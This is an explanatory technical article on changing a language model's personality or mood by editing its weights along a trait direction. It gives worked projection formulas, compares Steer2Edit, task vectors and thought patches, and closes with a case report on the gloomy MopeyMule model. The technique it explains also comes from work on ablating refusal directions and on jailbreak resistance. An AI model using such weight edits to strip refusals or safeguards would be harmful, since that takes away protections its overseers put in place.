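# Installing persistent personality and mood traits in language models by training-free weight orthogonalization

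## Personality, mood and the weights of a language model

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, computing at each step which piece is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, and most of them sound cheerful, polite and eager to help. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) illustrates a way to change this style with an example about space travel. An ordinary model might begin "Space travel is a great adventure...", while an edited copy of the same model begins "Space travel? Another dream of humanity..." The researchers made the copy gloomy by default by changing some of the numbers stored inside the model through a direct calculation, without prompting it to be gloomy or training it on gloomy text.

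Researchers call the calculation weight orthogonalization. It first appeared in a study of how models refuse requests, and other people soon used it to change models' temperament. One example is MopeyMule, a melancholic variant of Meta's Llama 3 hosted on Hugging Face, a site where people share models.

Users care a lot about a model's manner. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, recalls that an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o that August, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying users in about 24 hours.

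### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the fixed numbers that it learned in training and applies to every input. Llama 3 8B, a small model popular with researchers, has about eight billion of them, arranged in tables called matrices. Activations are the temporary numbers that a model computes while processing a particular text and uses to produce its output. When a conversation ends, the activations disappear and the weights remain unchanged.

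A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update, then adds the update to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. After layer 20, it equals the token's starting vector plus the updates from the first 20 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

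Weight orthogonalization changes the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream. One belongs to the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other to the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately.

A direction in the residual stream is a list of 4,096 numbers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea that such directions can carry meaning to Word2vec, a 2013 method for representing words as vectors. In Word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Work on personality applies the same arithmetic to whole responses.

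### How to find a trait direction

Researchers give a model the same questions twice, once with the trait requested in a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and once without that prompt. They then average the activations from each set and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers instead of thousands, and the trait is gloom. Two questions with the gloomy prompt give activations of (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average to (5, 6). The same questions without the prompt give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the trait direction, (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

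The direction can now be used to measure or change activations. If some new text produces the activation (2, 1), its reading along the gloom direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding five units of the direction to that activation gives (2 + 3, 1 + 4) = (5, 5) and raises the reading to 7.

Actual studies use far more data and differ in what they compare. Xu and Sheng run 10,000 harmless instructions with and without a style prompt and record the activation at the last token. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, instead compare answers to prompts that ask for the trait with answers to prompts that discourage it. They pair 20 questions with five prompts of each kind and sample ten answers to each pairing, for a total of 1,000 answers a side. A second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.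 The researchers discard answers that score below 50 for coherence or fall on the wrong side of 50 for the trait. They average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer, and then over the answers. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies a similar procedure to 240 traits, including "speculative", "dramatic" and "acerbic".

Every layer yields its own direction, so a method has to select one. Xu and Sheng discard the top and bottom 5% of layers, test the remaining candidates and have GPT-4 pick the one with the best stylistic effect. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses the same layer, about halfway up the model, for all traits.

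Subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If gloomy answers also tend to be short, the "gloom" direction will be partly a shortness direction. The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Comparing with unprompted answers measures the distance from the model's default, while comparing with answers in which the trait is suppressed measures the distance from something like the opposite trait. A difference between averages also does not prove that the direction causes anything. Testing that requires pushing the model along the direction and examining the text it produces.

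### Four ways to give a model a manner

Four common ways to change a language model's manner are writing a system prompt, training it further, editing its weights directly, and shifting its activations along a direction while it runs.

| Method | What persists | What it costs | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing beyond the conversations that include it | Some text, which takes up room in every conversation | Whoever writes the prompt, and sometimes a user who argues with it |
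| Runtime steering | The effect, as long as the extra code runs | Finding the direction, then an addition at every token | Whoever runs the model |
| Training | Changed weights, or an adapter (a small trained set of weight changes added to the model) | Thousands of examples and a training run for each character | Whoever can drop the adapter, restore the old weights or train again |
| Direct weight edit | Changed weights | Finding the direction, then one calculation on the matrices | Whoever has the original weights or can reverse the change |

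Companies often use system prompts to set a model's manner. In November 2025, according to the software developer Willison, Anthropic told three Claude models in their system prompts that they need not apologize to people who insult them. But a prompt's effect weakens as a conversation goes on. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models drifted towards the way they respond with no character assigned, and they drifted faster when users brought practical tasks than when users asked the character about itself. The instruction was still available to the models throughout, because every dialogue fitted within their context windows (the amount of text that a model can take in at once). Repeating the instruction at every turn is a possible remedy,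 but in a test by Xu and Sheng the repetitions used up 40% of an 8,192-token window.

Runtime steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the trait direction and α is the edit strength. It adds no text to the conversation, but it needs software that can change activations between layers. Perin and colleagues consider this a drawback because companies optimize their systems for speed around the standard computation. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can also leave such controls out, as Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Persona Unlearning*.

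AI companies use training to set the default character of their products. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of this method in *Open Character Training*. They describe a character in about ten first-person statements and have a larger model answer questions in that character. They then train a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own, and train it further on 12,000 transcripts in which it writes about itself or talks to itself. They did this for eleven characters on three models. Each character takes a lot of work, but the result is an adapter that its owner can remove.

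A direct weight edit needs no training examples in this sense. Perin and colleagues derive theirs from ordinary runs of the model and could evaluate each edited model on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The result is an ordinary model file that needs no extra code and runs no slower, and a user who only sees the chat window cannot turn the edit off. Someone with both the original and the edited file can reverse its effect. The maker of *Llama-3-Perky-Pat-Instruct-8B* on Hugging Face subtracted one set of weights from the other, applied the difference in reverse and got a more enthusiastic model out of a gloomy one.

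Lambert's lecture ranks prompting, steering and training in order of increasing effect and effort. Lambert co-authored *Open Character Training*, so the lecture's placement of training at the top is not an independent judgment. Direct weight edits are hard to place in this ranking because they take about as much effort as steering but, like training, change the weights. Much of the effort of character training would look unnecessary if these edits produced the same kind of character. A mere caricature of that character would instead suggest that training changes something that a single direction doesn't capture.

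### What a trait score measures

A trait is a lasting manner of responding, such as shyness or sycophancy (flattery and automatic agreement). A mood is an emotional tone, such as sadness or cheerfulness. A person's mood passes, but a sad tone written into a model's weights stays, so in an edited model a mood is almost the same as a trait. Both words describe the model's output, and Li and colleagues make this precise for a persona, their term for a consistent set of tendencies across responses. For a given system prompt and question, they rate how strongly each possible response shows the persona, then average the ratings, weighting each by how likely the model is to give that response.

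The rating usually comes from another language model, called the judge, and the scale and instructions vary between studies. Perin and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues use five grades and do not tell the judge which method produced the response. Xu and Sheng ask the judge for a yes or a no and tell it to answer no only if the response clearly lacks the style, so doubtful cases count as successes. A 95% success rate under that rule does not mean the same thing as a trait score of 95 on the scale from 0 to 100.

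Average trait scores can also be misleading. Perin and colleagues observe that middling scores often occur because some prompts reliably bring out the trait and others hardly bring it out at all, so the model has the trait only on some subjects. A low score can mean that the text has become incoherent. When Li and colleagues tried to remove impoliteness from Llama 3.1 8B with two standard training methods for making models forget, the models scored 73.7 and 75.0 out of 100 for forgetting. Their scores for response quality were 1.1 and 1.0. The absence of rudeness in incoherent text does not show that a model's personality has changed, so a trait score is hard to interpret without a coherence score.

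Scores of this kind rate what a model writes and give no evidence about whether it feels anything. A judge that gives "what's the point?" a 90 for gloom has rated only the sentence. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) notes that models may write that they are happy to help or sorry for a mistake. In the study behind it, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This finding concerns how the model computes its text and does not settle whether there is any experience behind it.

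### What the evidence must answer

Whether an edit works is the easiest thing to check. The edited model should score higher on the trait and stay coherent on questions that weren't used to find the direction. A system prompt asking for the same trait is a natural comparison, since the direction came from such a prompt.

The changed weights stay in the model file, but their effect on the text could still weaken or disappear during a long conversation, under a contrary prompt or after further training.

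An edit generalizes if it also works in settings unlike the one used to build it. Li and colleagues, who remove personas by training, build their method on 150 questions and test it on 50 others, with reworded instructions. Perin and colleagues move further from the original setting and test an edit for "evil" on a set of stories about moral judgment. Researchers also commonly check whether an edit affects general knowledge, using MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and arithmetic reasoning, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Other traits need checking as well, because a trait direction can capture much more than the intended trait.

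The hardest question is what a successful edit shows about depth of character, meaning how far a personality is bound up with the rest of a model's behaviour and resists removal, rather than being a separable setting of tone. Maiya and colleagues liken this to the difference between an actor's performance and the same actor's behaviour offstage, and they test for it in two ways. In the first test, they append an instruction to drop any role-play and respond naturally, in eight different wordings, to 500 prompts. A classifier, a small model trained to tell the eleven characters apart, then predicts the character from the response. In the second, the unmodified model writes the first answer of a conversation, and the modified model continues after the request "Tell me more". If the character is shallow, the modified model reverts to the style of the first answer.

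Li and colleagues give a stricter criterion for removal. A persona counts as inaccessible when its expected score stays at or below a small tolerance ε for every system prompt that requests it and every question that could elicit it. Nobody can try every prompt, so an experiment can disprove inaccessibility but not prove it.

Resistance is half of the definition. Testing the other half means changing the trait and checking whether the model's decisions change with it. Maiya and colleagues asked sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of Llama 3.1 8B where to buy steroids. All of them declined, each in its own voice, so in this example the trait changed the tone but not the decision.

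The two halves can support opposite conclusions. An edit acts on every token, so its effect may persist for purely mechanical reasons when the model is told to drop the act. Runtime steering, an external intervention that its operator can switch off at will, did well on the first of Maiya and colleagues' tests in two of the three models. Passing that test is therefore weak evidence of depth unless the trait is also hard to remove or changes other behaviour.

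A successful edit may bring out a trait the model already had rather than create a new one. Li and colleagues write that a model learns a broad range of voices in its first phase of training, on huge amounts of human writing, and that later training makes the helpful assistant the default without erasing the others. Xu and Sheng reach a compatible view from their failures. Their edits could bring out a general tone, but when they tried to create a botanist specializing in subtropical orchids, the model gave inconsistent answers that lacked the expertise. On this account, a gloomy edit shows that the model could already produce gloomy writing and that one direction is enough to bring it out, but not that the cheerfulness it replaced depended on a single direction.

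## Mathematical analysis: how a trait direction becomes a weight edit

The formula for an edit partly determines whether it can give a model a new trait or only strengthen one the model already shows. The formula for removing a direction is short and exact. Reversing its sign does something less useful than installing a trait, and several later methods use other formulas to install traits.

In the formulas below, r is a trait direction of length one. The dot product r·o is the reading of a vector o along r, calculated as in the gloom example. r rᵀ is a square table that holds every product of two numbers from r. Multiplying it by o gives r(r·o), the part of o that lies along r.

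### Removing a direction from one matrix

Suppose that a matrix W receives an input z and adds the output o = Wz to the residual stream. Subtracting the part of the output that lies along r gives

o′ = o − r(r·o)

After the edit, the output's component along r is r·o − (r·r)(r·o), which is zero because r·r = 1. The components perpendicular to r do not change.

Software can perform this subtraction every time the model runs. It can also perform it once, on the matrix, because o is simply Wz:

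o′ = Wz − r rᵀWz = (W − r rᵀW)z

The edited matrix gives the projected output for every possible input. Including an edit strength α gives the general removal edit:

W′ = W − α r rᵀW

The edit multiplies each output's component along r by (1 − α), where α is the edit strength. A strength of 1 removes the component, 0.5 halves it, and 1.2 reverses its sign, turning 5 into −1. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) uses strengths between 0 and 1 to weaken a behaviour without eliminating it.

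For example, let r be the gloom direction (0.6, 0.8), and let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). Then rᵀW is (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = (3, 2), and r rᵀW has the rows (1.8, 1.2) and (2.4, 1.6). Subtracting r rᵀW from W leaves the rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). For the input (1, 0), the original matrix gives (1, 3), whose component along the gloom direction is 3. The edited matrix gives (−0.8, 0.6), whose component along that direction is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

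*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced this operation and proved that editing the weights is equivalent to projecting activations at runtime.

### From one matrix to the whole model

An edited matrix writes nothing along r, but it doesn't erase what other matrices have already written there. If one unedited matrix adds a component along r to the residual stream, every later layer can read it. Removing r completely therefore requires editing every matrix that writes to the stream.

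The proof goes step by step along the stream. Let x be the stream just before a matrix W adds its output. Projecting the stream just after the addition gives

x + Wz − r(r·x) − r rᵀWz

If x has no component along r, the third term is zero, and the rest equals x + W′z, the stream that results from using the edited matrix. This new stream also has no component along r, so the argument applies again at the next matrix. The argument also requires that each token's starting vector have no component along r. That vector comes from the embedding matrix, so the edit must cover the embedding matrix as well as the attention and feed-forward output matrices of every layer. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, that is 65 matrices. The position-embedding matrix in some older designs needs the same projection, as does any constant that a layer adds to its output.

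Under these conditions, the edited model and the model with runtime projection after every write produce the same activations and text, apart from rounding. For weight changes in general, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) establishes only a first-order match with activation shifts, which may break down when the changes are large.

*The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent harm to themselves, confirms the main prediction. After the researchers removed a direction from the embeddings and from the attention and feed-forward outputs, the last token's component along that direction was zero at every layer throughout generation. Projecting the direction out at runtime did not bring the component to zero, whether it was done at all layers, a band of layers or a single layer. This is expected for a single layer or a band, because later layers can write the component back.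 But projecting after every write should have reached zero, so the all-layer result suggests that the implementation is responsible, a possibility the researchers also raise.

Removing a component completely may still leave some of the behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projected one direction out at all 80 layers of a model and repeated the test with two halves of its data. The unwanted behaviour remained in nine completions in one half and five in the other. The direction accounted for most of the behaviour, and the rest presumably depended on other directions.

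Full removal can also push the model past its neutral default. In the gloom example from the previous section, the unprompted activations average (2, 2), a reading of 2.8 along the gloom direction, and the gloomy ones average (5, 6), a reading of 7.8. Full removal sets both readings to zero, which is 2.8 units further from gloom than the model's default. A model without the gloom direction may therefore differ from the ordinary model even on ordinary questions.

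### Why reversing the sign does not install a trait

Reversing the sign of the removal edit gives

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

This formula multiplies every output's reading along r by 1 + α. If r = (1, 0) and α = 1.2, the first number of each output is its reading for the trait, and the formula multiplies it by 2.2. An output of (0.5, 2) becomes (1.1, 2), which is closer to the trait, while (−0.5, 2) becomes (−1.1, 2), which is further from it. An output of (0, 2) doesn't change. Amplification therefore cannot induce a feature that was not already present, as Glass and colleagues also conclude.

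The formula gives the same edit for a trait direction r and its opposite, −r, because the minus signs cancel in r rᵀ. The edit stretches the model's outputs along this axis in both directions, so each output moves further in whichever direction it already points. If happiness and sadness were exactly opposite directions, their edits would be identical. Xu and Sheng include both among their eight styles, but they measure each style's direction relative to the model's neutral answers, so the two need not be opposites.

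When the reversed edit produces a gloomy model, it is probably because the model's default activations already lie on the gloomy side of zero. With the default reading of 2.8 from the example, a strength of 1.2 gives 2.8 × 2.2 = 6.16, most of the way to the gloomy average of 7.8. If the default were −2.8, the same edit would give −6.16. This calculation treats the residual stream as a sum of outputs that the edit scales separately. In a real model, changes to early layers also alter the inputs to later layers, so the final reading may be quite different.

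This feedback makes the strength hard to choose. Xu and Sheng tried values from 0.5 to 1.9 and found that the best fell between 1.1 and 1.4 for every style. Lower values did not bring out the style, and higher ones made the text less coherent. Glass and colleagues amplified a direction for short answers and found in preliminary tests that a strength of 1 at every layer produced degenerate text. They therefore gave each layer its own strength, chosen to shorten answers while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones.

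The equivalence with runtime changes is also weaker for amplification than for removal. Glass and colleagues equate the amplified matrix with the runtime rule h′ = h + α r(r·h). The two match when h is the output of a single matrix, but not when h is the whole residual stream and the rule runs after every write, because each step then amplifies all the earlier contributions again. Suppose three matrices each write one unit along r, and α is 1.2. Editing the weights turns each unit into 2.2, for a total of 6.6. The runtime rule instead multiplies the running total by 2.2 after each write, which gives 2.2, then 7.04, then about 17.7. Full removal avoids this problem because projecting out r twice has the same effect as doing it once.

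### Setting the trait to a fixed level

An installation formula should move an output towards the trait wherever it starts. Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024), in *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, give one that does. They describe their method as an adaptation of weight orthogonalization, but its central step replaces the reading along r instead of multiplying it:

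a′ = a − r(r·a) + αm r

Here a is an activation and m is the average component of activations along r when the model is prompted to show the trait. The formula replaces the component of a along r, whatever its sign, with a fixed amount. With r = (1, 0), m = 3 and α = 1, the activations (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, 2) both become (3, 2).

In tests on Llama 3 8B, Allbert and colleagues found that α worked between 1.3 and 1.4. Smaller values hardly changed the model's behaviour, and larger ones garbled the text. The range resembles Xu and Sheng's, but the numbers mean different things, because α multiplies the trait's average reading, while Xu and Sheng's strength multiplies what a matrix already writes. In the replacement formula, an α of 1 should reproduce the average reading exactly. A higher value may have been needed because a single direction captures only part of what the prompt does. Another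 possible explanation is that r was not scaled to length one. The printed formulas don't include that scaling, and without it the subtraction doesn't remove the component exactly.

As printed, the replacement formula acts on activations while the model runs. Turning it into a weight edit requires storing the constant αm r in the model. A bias, a fixed vector that many neural network layers add to their output, can store it, but a weight matrix can't, because multiplying a zero input by a matrix always gives zero.

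Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, state the general rule. A runtime change folds exactly into a linear layer if it is affine, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector c. If the layer computes Wz + b, then

M(Wz + b) + c = (MW)z + (Mb + c)

The new matrix is MW and the new bias is Mb + c. For ordinary runtime steering, M is the identity matrix I, which leaves a vector unchanged, and c = αr, so steering with a fixed vector only changes the bias. Glass and colleagues write that such an offset cannot be absorbed into weights. This is true of weight matrices, but a bias can absorb it. The replacement formula is also affine, with M = I − r rᵀ and c = αm r. Applying it to the whole residual stream takes more work than steering because it must also cancel what earlier matrices wrote along r.

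There are theoretical reasons to add a constant. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that, among affine changes that make one group's average activation match another's, the best by squared distance adds the difference between the two averages. This supports the usual way of computing a trait direction, but matching the averages can leave other differences in place. If gloomy activations are also more scattered than neutral ones, adding a constant shifts the neutral activations without spreading them out. According to *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), when activations follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, adding a constant is the optimal change only if the two groups have the same covariance, meaning the same pattern of scatter.

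Zhu and Khalili use this extra freedom by fitting a curved score for a concept and pushing each activation in the direction that raises the score fastest, so the push depends on where the activation lies. They prove that the push is affine only if the score is a polynomial of degree two or less. With a more complicated score, the push must be recalculated at every token and cannot become an ordinary weight edit by this route.

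Some models lack the necessary biases, including Google's Gemma 3, whose feed-forward output has none. Instead of adding one, *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) fits a change to the output matrix that approximates the shift on a sample of activations. A matrix edit can approximate a constant shift if the inputs share a component that the edit can act on.

### What an edit writes, and what triggers it

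Many of these edits fit a single form, which Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use to derive their own method:

change in W = λ u kᵀ

This rank-one edit combines an output direction u with an input direction k. For an input z, it adds λ(k·z)u to the output. The direction u determines what is added, k determines which inputs trigger the edit and whether it moves the output towards the trait or away from it, and λ scales the change. If k·z were the same positive number for every input, the edit would act exactly like a bias.

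Sun and colleagues prove that u must lie along the trait direction r if the edit is to change nothing at right angles to it. To choose k, they reason that a component of the model already writes more along r for some inputs than for others, and that the edit should follow the same pattern. They therefore use k = Wᵀr, the choice whose effect correlates most strongly, across inputs, with what the component already writes along r.

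Weight orthogonalization uses the same input direction, Wᵀr, since α r rᵀW = α r(Wᵀr)ᵀ. The theorem supports this choice for adjusting a behaviour that a component already handles, but not its use for a trait that the component hardly expresses.

Steer2Edit differs from orthogonalization mainly in how it sets the strength. It divides the model into small components: the output matrix of each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention block) and the output weights of each feed-forward neuron. It then gives every component a score g, the cosine of the angle between the trait direction and the component's output for its average input. A score near 1 means that the component usually writes towards the trait, a score near −1 that it usually writes against it. The strength follows by soft thresholding:

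λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρβ, 0) / (ρ(1 − β))

ρ controls the overall size of the edit, and β controls how many components it leaves unchanged (Sun and colleagues write α for β). With ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the threshold is 0.2. A head that scores 0.5 gets a strength of 1, one that scores −0.35 gets −0.5, and one that scores 0.1 gets no edit.

The signed strength partly solves the problem with amplification. When a component's average output points against the trait, Steer2Edit gives it a negative strength, which multiplies the negative reading and pushes the average output towards the trait. A matrix with the output (−0.5, 2) would now move towards the trait. But because the sign is set by the average output, the same negative strength pushes the component's output away from the trait on any input where it already points towards it.

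Sun and colleagues tested their choices on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), truthfulness and shorter reasoning, not on personality. They combined success at the target and performance on other tasks into one score, averaged over six pairings of model and task. The full method scored 0.427. Using the component's average input as k lowered the score to 0.309, mostly because performance on other tasks fell. Using the input direction that the matrix amplifies most gave 0.349, with better performance on other tasks but a weaker effect on the target. Leaving out the cosine's correction for output size reduced the score to 0.039, because layers with large activations then dominated the edit.

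The best edits for jailbreak resistance and truthfulness changed a few attention heads, while the best edits for shorter reasoning changed many neurons. Knowing which pattern a mood follows would be useful, because editing a few heads could have different side effects from editing thousands of neurons.

### Training-free task vectors

Perin and colleagues keep the trait direction as u but build k so that the edit can write the trait even where the original matrix did not. They call these edits training-free task vectors, after an older method that subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights.

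Their construction begins with the singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple parts. Every matrix W is a sum of terms σᵢqᵢpᵢᵀ, where pᵢ is an input direction, qᵢ is an output direction and σᵢ is a positive number that gives the strength of the connection between them. The input directions are at right angles to one another and have length one, and so are the output directions. If μ is the average input to the matrix, the input direction of the edit is

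k = the sum of sign(μ·pᵢ) σᵢpᵢ

and the edited matrix is W + α r kᵀ. In effect, the edit takes each connection in the original matrix, keeps its input and strength, and redirects its output to the trait direction. The sign makes each connection push towards the trait when it receives the average input.

In the same decomposition, orthogonalization uses Wᵀr, which equals the sum of (r·qᵢ)σᵢpᵢ, so each connection contributes in proportion to how much it already writes along the trait direction. Perin and colleagues replace r·qᵢ with a plus or minus sign taken from the average input.

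| Edit | Input direction k | Strength | Effect on a matrix that writes nothing along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight orthogonalization | Wᵀr | One value for all matrices, or one per layer | None |
| Steer2Edit | Wᵀr, scaled to length one | A signed value for each head and neuron | None |
| Training-free task vector | Sum of sign(μ·pᵢ)σᵢpᵢ | One value for a chosen band of layers | Adds output along r |

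Perin and colleagues prove three properties of the edit. The first is that, before multiplication by α, the edit has the same norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) as the original matrix W. Because r has length one and the pᵢ are at right angles to each other, the squared norm of the edit is the sum of the σᵢ², which is also the squared norm of W. A strength of α = 0.04 therefore produces a change with 4% of W's norm, in any layer of any model.

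Under the steering property, the edit moves the average input's output towards the trait, or at worst leaves it unchanged. The shift is proportional to k·μ, which equals the sum of σᵢ|μ·pᵢ| and so cannot be negative. A small example shows both properties. Let W have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), with average input μ = (2, −1) and trait direction r = (0.6, 0.8). The input directions pᵢ are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with σᵢ values of 3 and 1, so k is (3, −1). The edit has the rows (1.8, −0.6) and (2.4, −0.8), and its squared entries add up to 10, as do those of W. For the average input, k·μ is 6 + 1 = 7, so an edit strength of 0.05 adds 0.35 units of the trait. The guarantee covers only the average input, so the edit can move individual tokens away from the trait. For the input z = (−1, 2), k·z is −3 − 2 = −5, and the same edit subtracts 0.25 units.

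When k is fixed, the edit is linear in the trait direction, so the edit for a weighted sum of two directions equals the same weighted sum of their edits. A user can therefore subtract an edit to suppress a trait, or add two edits to get both traits. This linearity is exact only if both edits use the same average input, μ. Perin and colleagues estimate μ separately for each trait, from that trait's collected answers, so the signs in k may differ and the rule is only approximate. Even exact linearity in the weights would not guarantee that the effects on behaviour add up, because later layers do not respond linearly.

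Xu and Sheng instead add the style directions into a single r before computing the edit r rᵀW, which creates cross-terms between the styles. If gloom is (1, 0) and poetry is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1). With a strength of 1, the edit adds the sum of the output's two coordinates to each coordinate. An output of (0.5, −2) gets −1.5 added to both coordinates and becomes (−1, −3.5), so a lack of poetry makes the output less gloomy. Two separate edits would not have this effect.

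The strengths that Perin and colleagues selected, from 0.03 to 0.05, are far smaller than Xu and Sheng's 1.1 to 1.4, but much of the gap comes from the units. Orthogonalization multiplies only the part of the matrix that writes along r. If the matrix's norm is spread evenly over 4,096 output directions, that part has 1/64 of the norm, so a strength of 1.2 changes the matrix by about 2%. Relative to the norm of the whole matrix, the two edits are of similar size. Xu and Sheng edit the output matrices of all layers, while Perin and colleagues edit only attention outputs, and for two of their traits only in layers 14 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When Perin and colleagues edited feed-forward outputs instead, they got weaker control and less coherent text.

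### How much of a prompt a weight edit can hold

Trait directions usually come from prompts, so a trait edit can seem like a prompt stored in the weights. Mazzawi and colleagues give this idea a precise meaning, building on an earlier proof by Dherin and colleagues that changing the weights can exactly reproduce the effect of a prompt, one token at a time.

Let a be the vector that reaches the feed-forward block for some token without the prompt, and let a + δ be the vector with it. The first matrix W of the block would compute W(a + δ) if the prompt were there. The following edited matrix gives the same result without the prompt:

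W + Wδaᵀ/(a·a)

Multiplying the edited matrix by a gives Wa + Wδ, because a·a cancels. The residual stream also carries the vector a around the block, so the block's output bias has to add the missing δ there. With both changes, the block's output is the same as if the model had read the prompt. But δ and a differ from token to token, so the edit has to be recalculated at every token, which makes it no more permanent than runtime steering.

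Mazzawi and colleagues therefore look for a single change to use for all tokens. For the bias, they choose the constant d that minimizes the sum of the squared distances to the individual shifts δᵢ. At the minimum, the slope of this sum is zero, so the differences d − δᵢ add up to zero and d is the average of the shifts. So the average difference between activations with and without a prompt is the best constant substitute for the prompt in the least-squares sense. This justifies a calculation that researchers had already been using because it worked.

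The best constant can still approximate a prompt's effect poorly. If a gloomy prompt shifts three tokens by 1, 2 and 9 units, the best constant is their mean, 4, which is wrong for every token. The theorem would still hold if the shifts varied a hundred times more, so it doesn't show how much of the prompt's effect a constant retains. Finding that out requires measuring how much the shifts vary.

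A matrix can respond to differences between tokens, so Mazzawi and colleagues also fit one. They choose the matrix M that brings Maᵢ as close as possible to Wδᵢ over all the sampled tokens. The solution is a sum of rank-one edits, with one output direction and one input direction for each token. It is unique only if the sampled vectors aᵢ span the whole space. They call the fitted constant a thought vector, the fitted matrix a thought matrix, and the pair a thought patch. The procedure runs the original model with the instruction and the patched model without it, then corrects the patched model one layer at a time.

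The test closest to a change of manner was detoxification, in which Gemma 3 1B had to rewrite toxic comments politely. The original comments had a toxicity rate of 90.53%. A patch made from ten examples lowered it to 6.22% without any instruction, compared with 6.7% for the unpatched model with the instruction. The patched model kept less of the content, scoring 62.16 on similarity of meaning to reference rewrites, compared with 68.09 for the instructed model.

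Patched models matched the instructed model's 100% accuracy on adding and multiplying three single-digit numbers, but reached 47.6% on naming capitals, compared with 79% for the instructed model.

The patches also worked less well when questions were reworded. Mazzawi and colleagues stored small invented dictionaries in the weights and asked the patched model for entries. With 16 entries, the model answered 98% of questions correctly when they followed the templates used to build the patch, but 53% when they followed new ones. With 32 entries, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7%. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to the patch overfitting to the form of particular prompts. A mood may survive rewording better because it doesn't require an exact answer, but they reported the template test only for dictionaries.

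The theorem covers some trait edits better than others. Mazzawi and colleagues compare activations on identical text with and without the instruction, then add the average shift as a constant. Xu and Sheng instead multiply the component along the trait direction. Perin and colleagues compare answers that differ in wording as well as in prompt, so the average difference partly reflects what the model had already written. The theorem does not prove that any of these trait edits behaves like the prompt used to derive it.

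## Case reports: models released with an altered temperament

Hobbyists were among the first to use weight orthogonalization to change a model's temperament. In 2024 they published edited models for download, usually with a short description and a few sample replies. They did no systematic testing, but their reports show what an edited model sounds like and how it goes wrong. The mathematics in the previous section can be used to check some of their explanations.

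### MopeyMule

In May 2024, a developer known as failspy released Llama-3-8B-Instruct-MopeyMule. People had been asking failspy whether weight orthogonalization could remove Llama 3's built-in positivity and whether it could bring out a feature as well as remove one, and the model was meant to answer both questions.

failspy took 1,024 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for training chat models, and ran the original model on them twice. The first run had no system prompt, and the second had one that asked for grumpy, irritable responses. Comparing the activations gave a direction, which failspy then strengthened in the weights.

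The edited model is listless even without a system prompt. When a user asked about the moon, it replied, "The moon is a big rock that goes around the Earth." When asked how the moon got there, it answered that it didn't know and was just a big rock too. It complained when asked for ideas for a niece's birthday party, but still did part of the job. It sighed, suggested balloons, cake or a present, and added that none of it would matter. When the user proposed a superhero theme, it grudgingly added a cape and some masks.

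failspy generated these replies at a temperature of 0.01, a setting at which a model picks the likeliest next token almost every time. They therefore show what the model is most likely to write and give no idea of how much its replies vary. They are also repetitive. The phrase "what's the point" appears in three of the six, and two contain the same sentence about the grand scheme of things. A low temperature encourages repetition in unedited models too, so the edit may not be the only cause.

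The system prompt asked for irritability, but failspy describes the result as melancholic and unengaged. An irritable assistant could be sharp and quick, whereas MopeyMule is vague and tired. Llama 3 may already have sounded tired when it followed the grumpy prompt, or the edit may have picked up only part of the prompt's effect, such as the low effort. Replies from the original model under the same prompt would help decide between these explanations, but failspy's description of MopeyMule doesn't include any.

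It doesn't include a formula or an edit strength either. failspy credits the orthogonalization technique of Arditi and colleagues and writes that the direction was "induced and amplified". This wording fits the removal formula with its sign reversed, W + α r rᵀW. The design of Llama 3 also supports this reading. Its attention and feed-forward output matrices have no biases, so an ordinary Llama 3 file can't store a constant vector that shifts the model towards gloom. The reversed formula is therefore the most likely method, though other matrix edits are possible.

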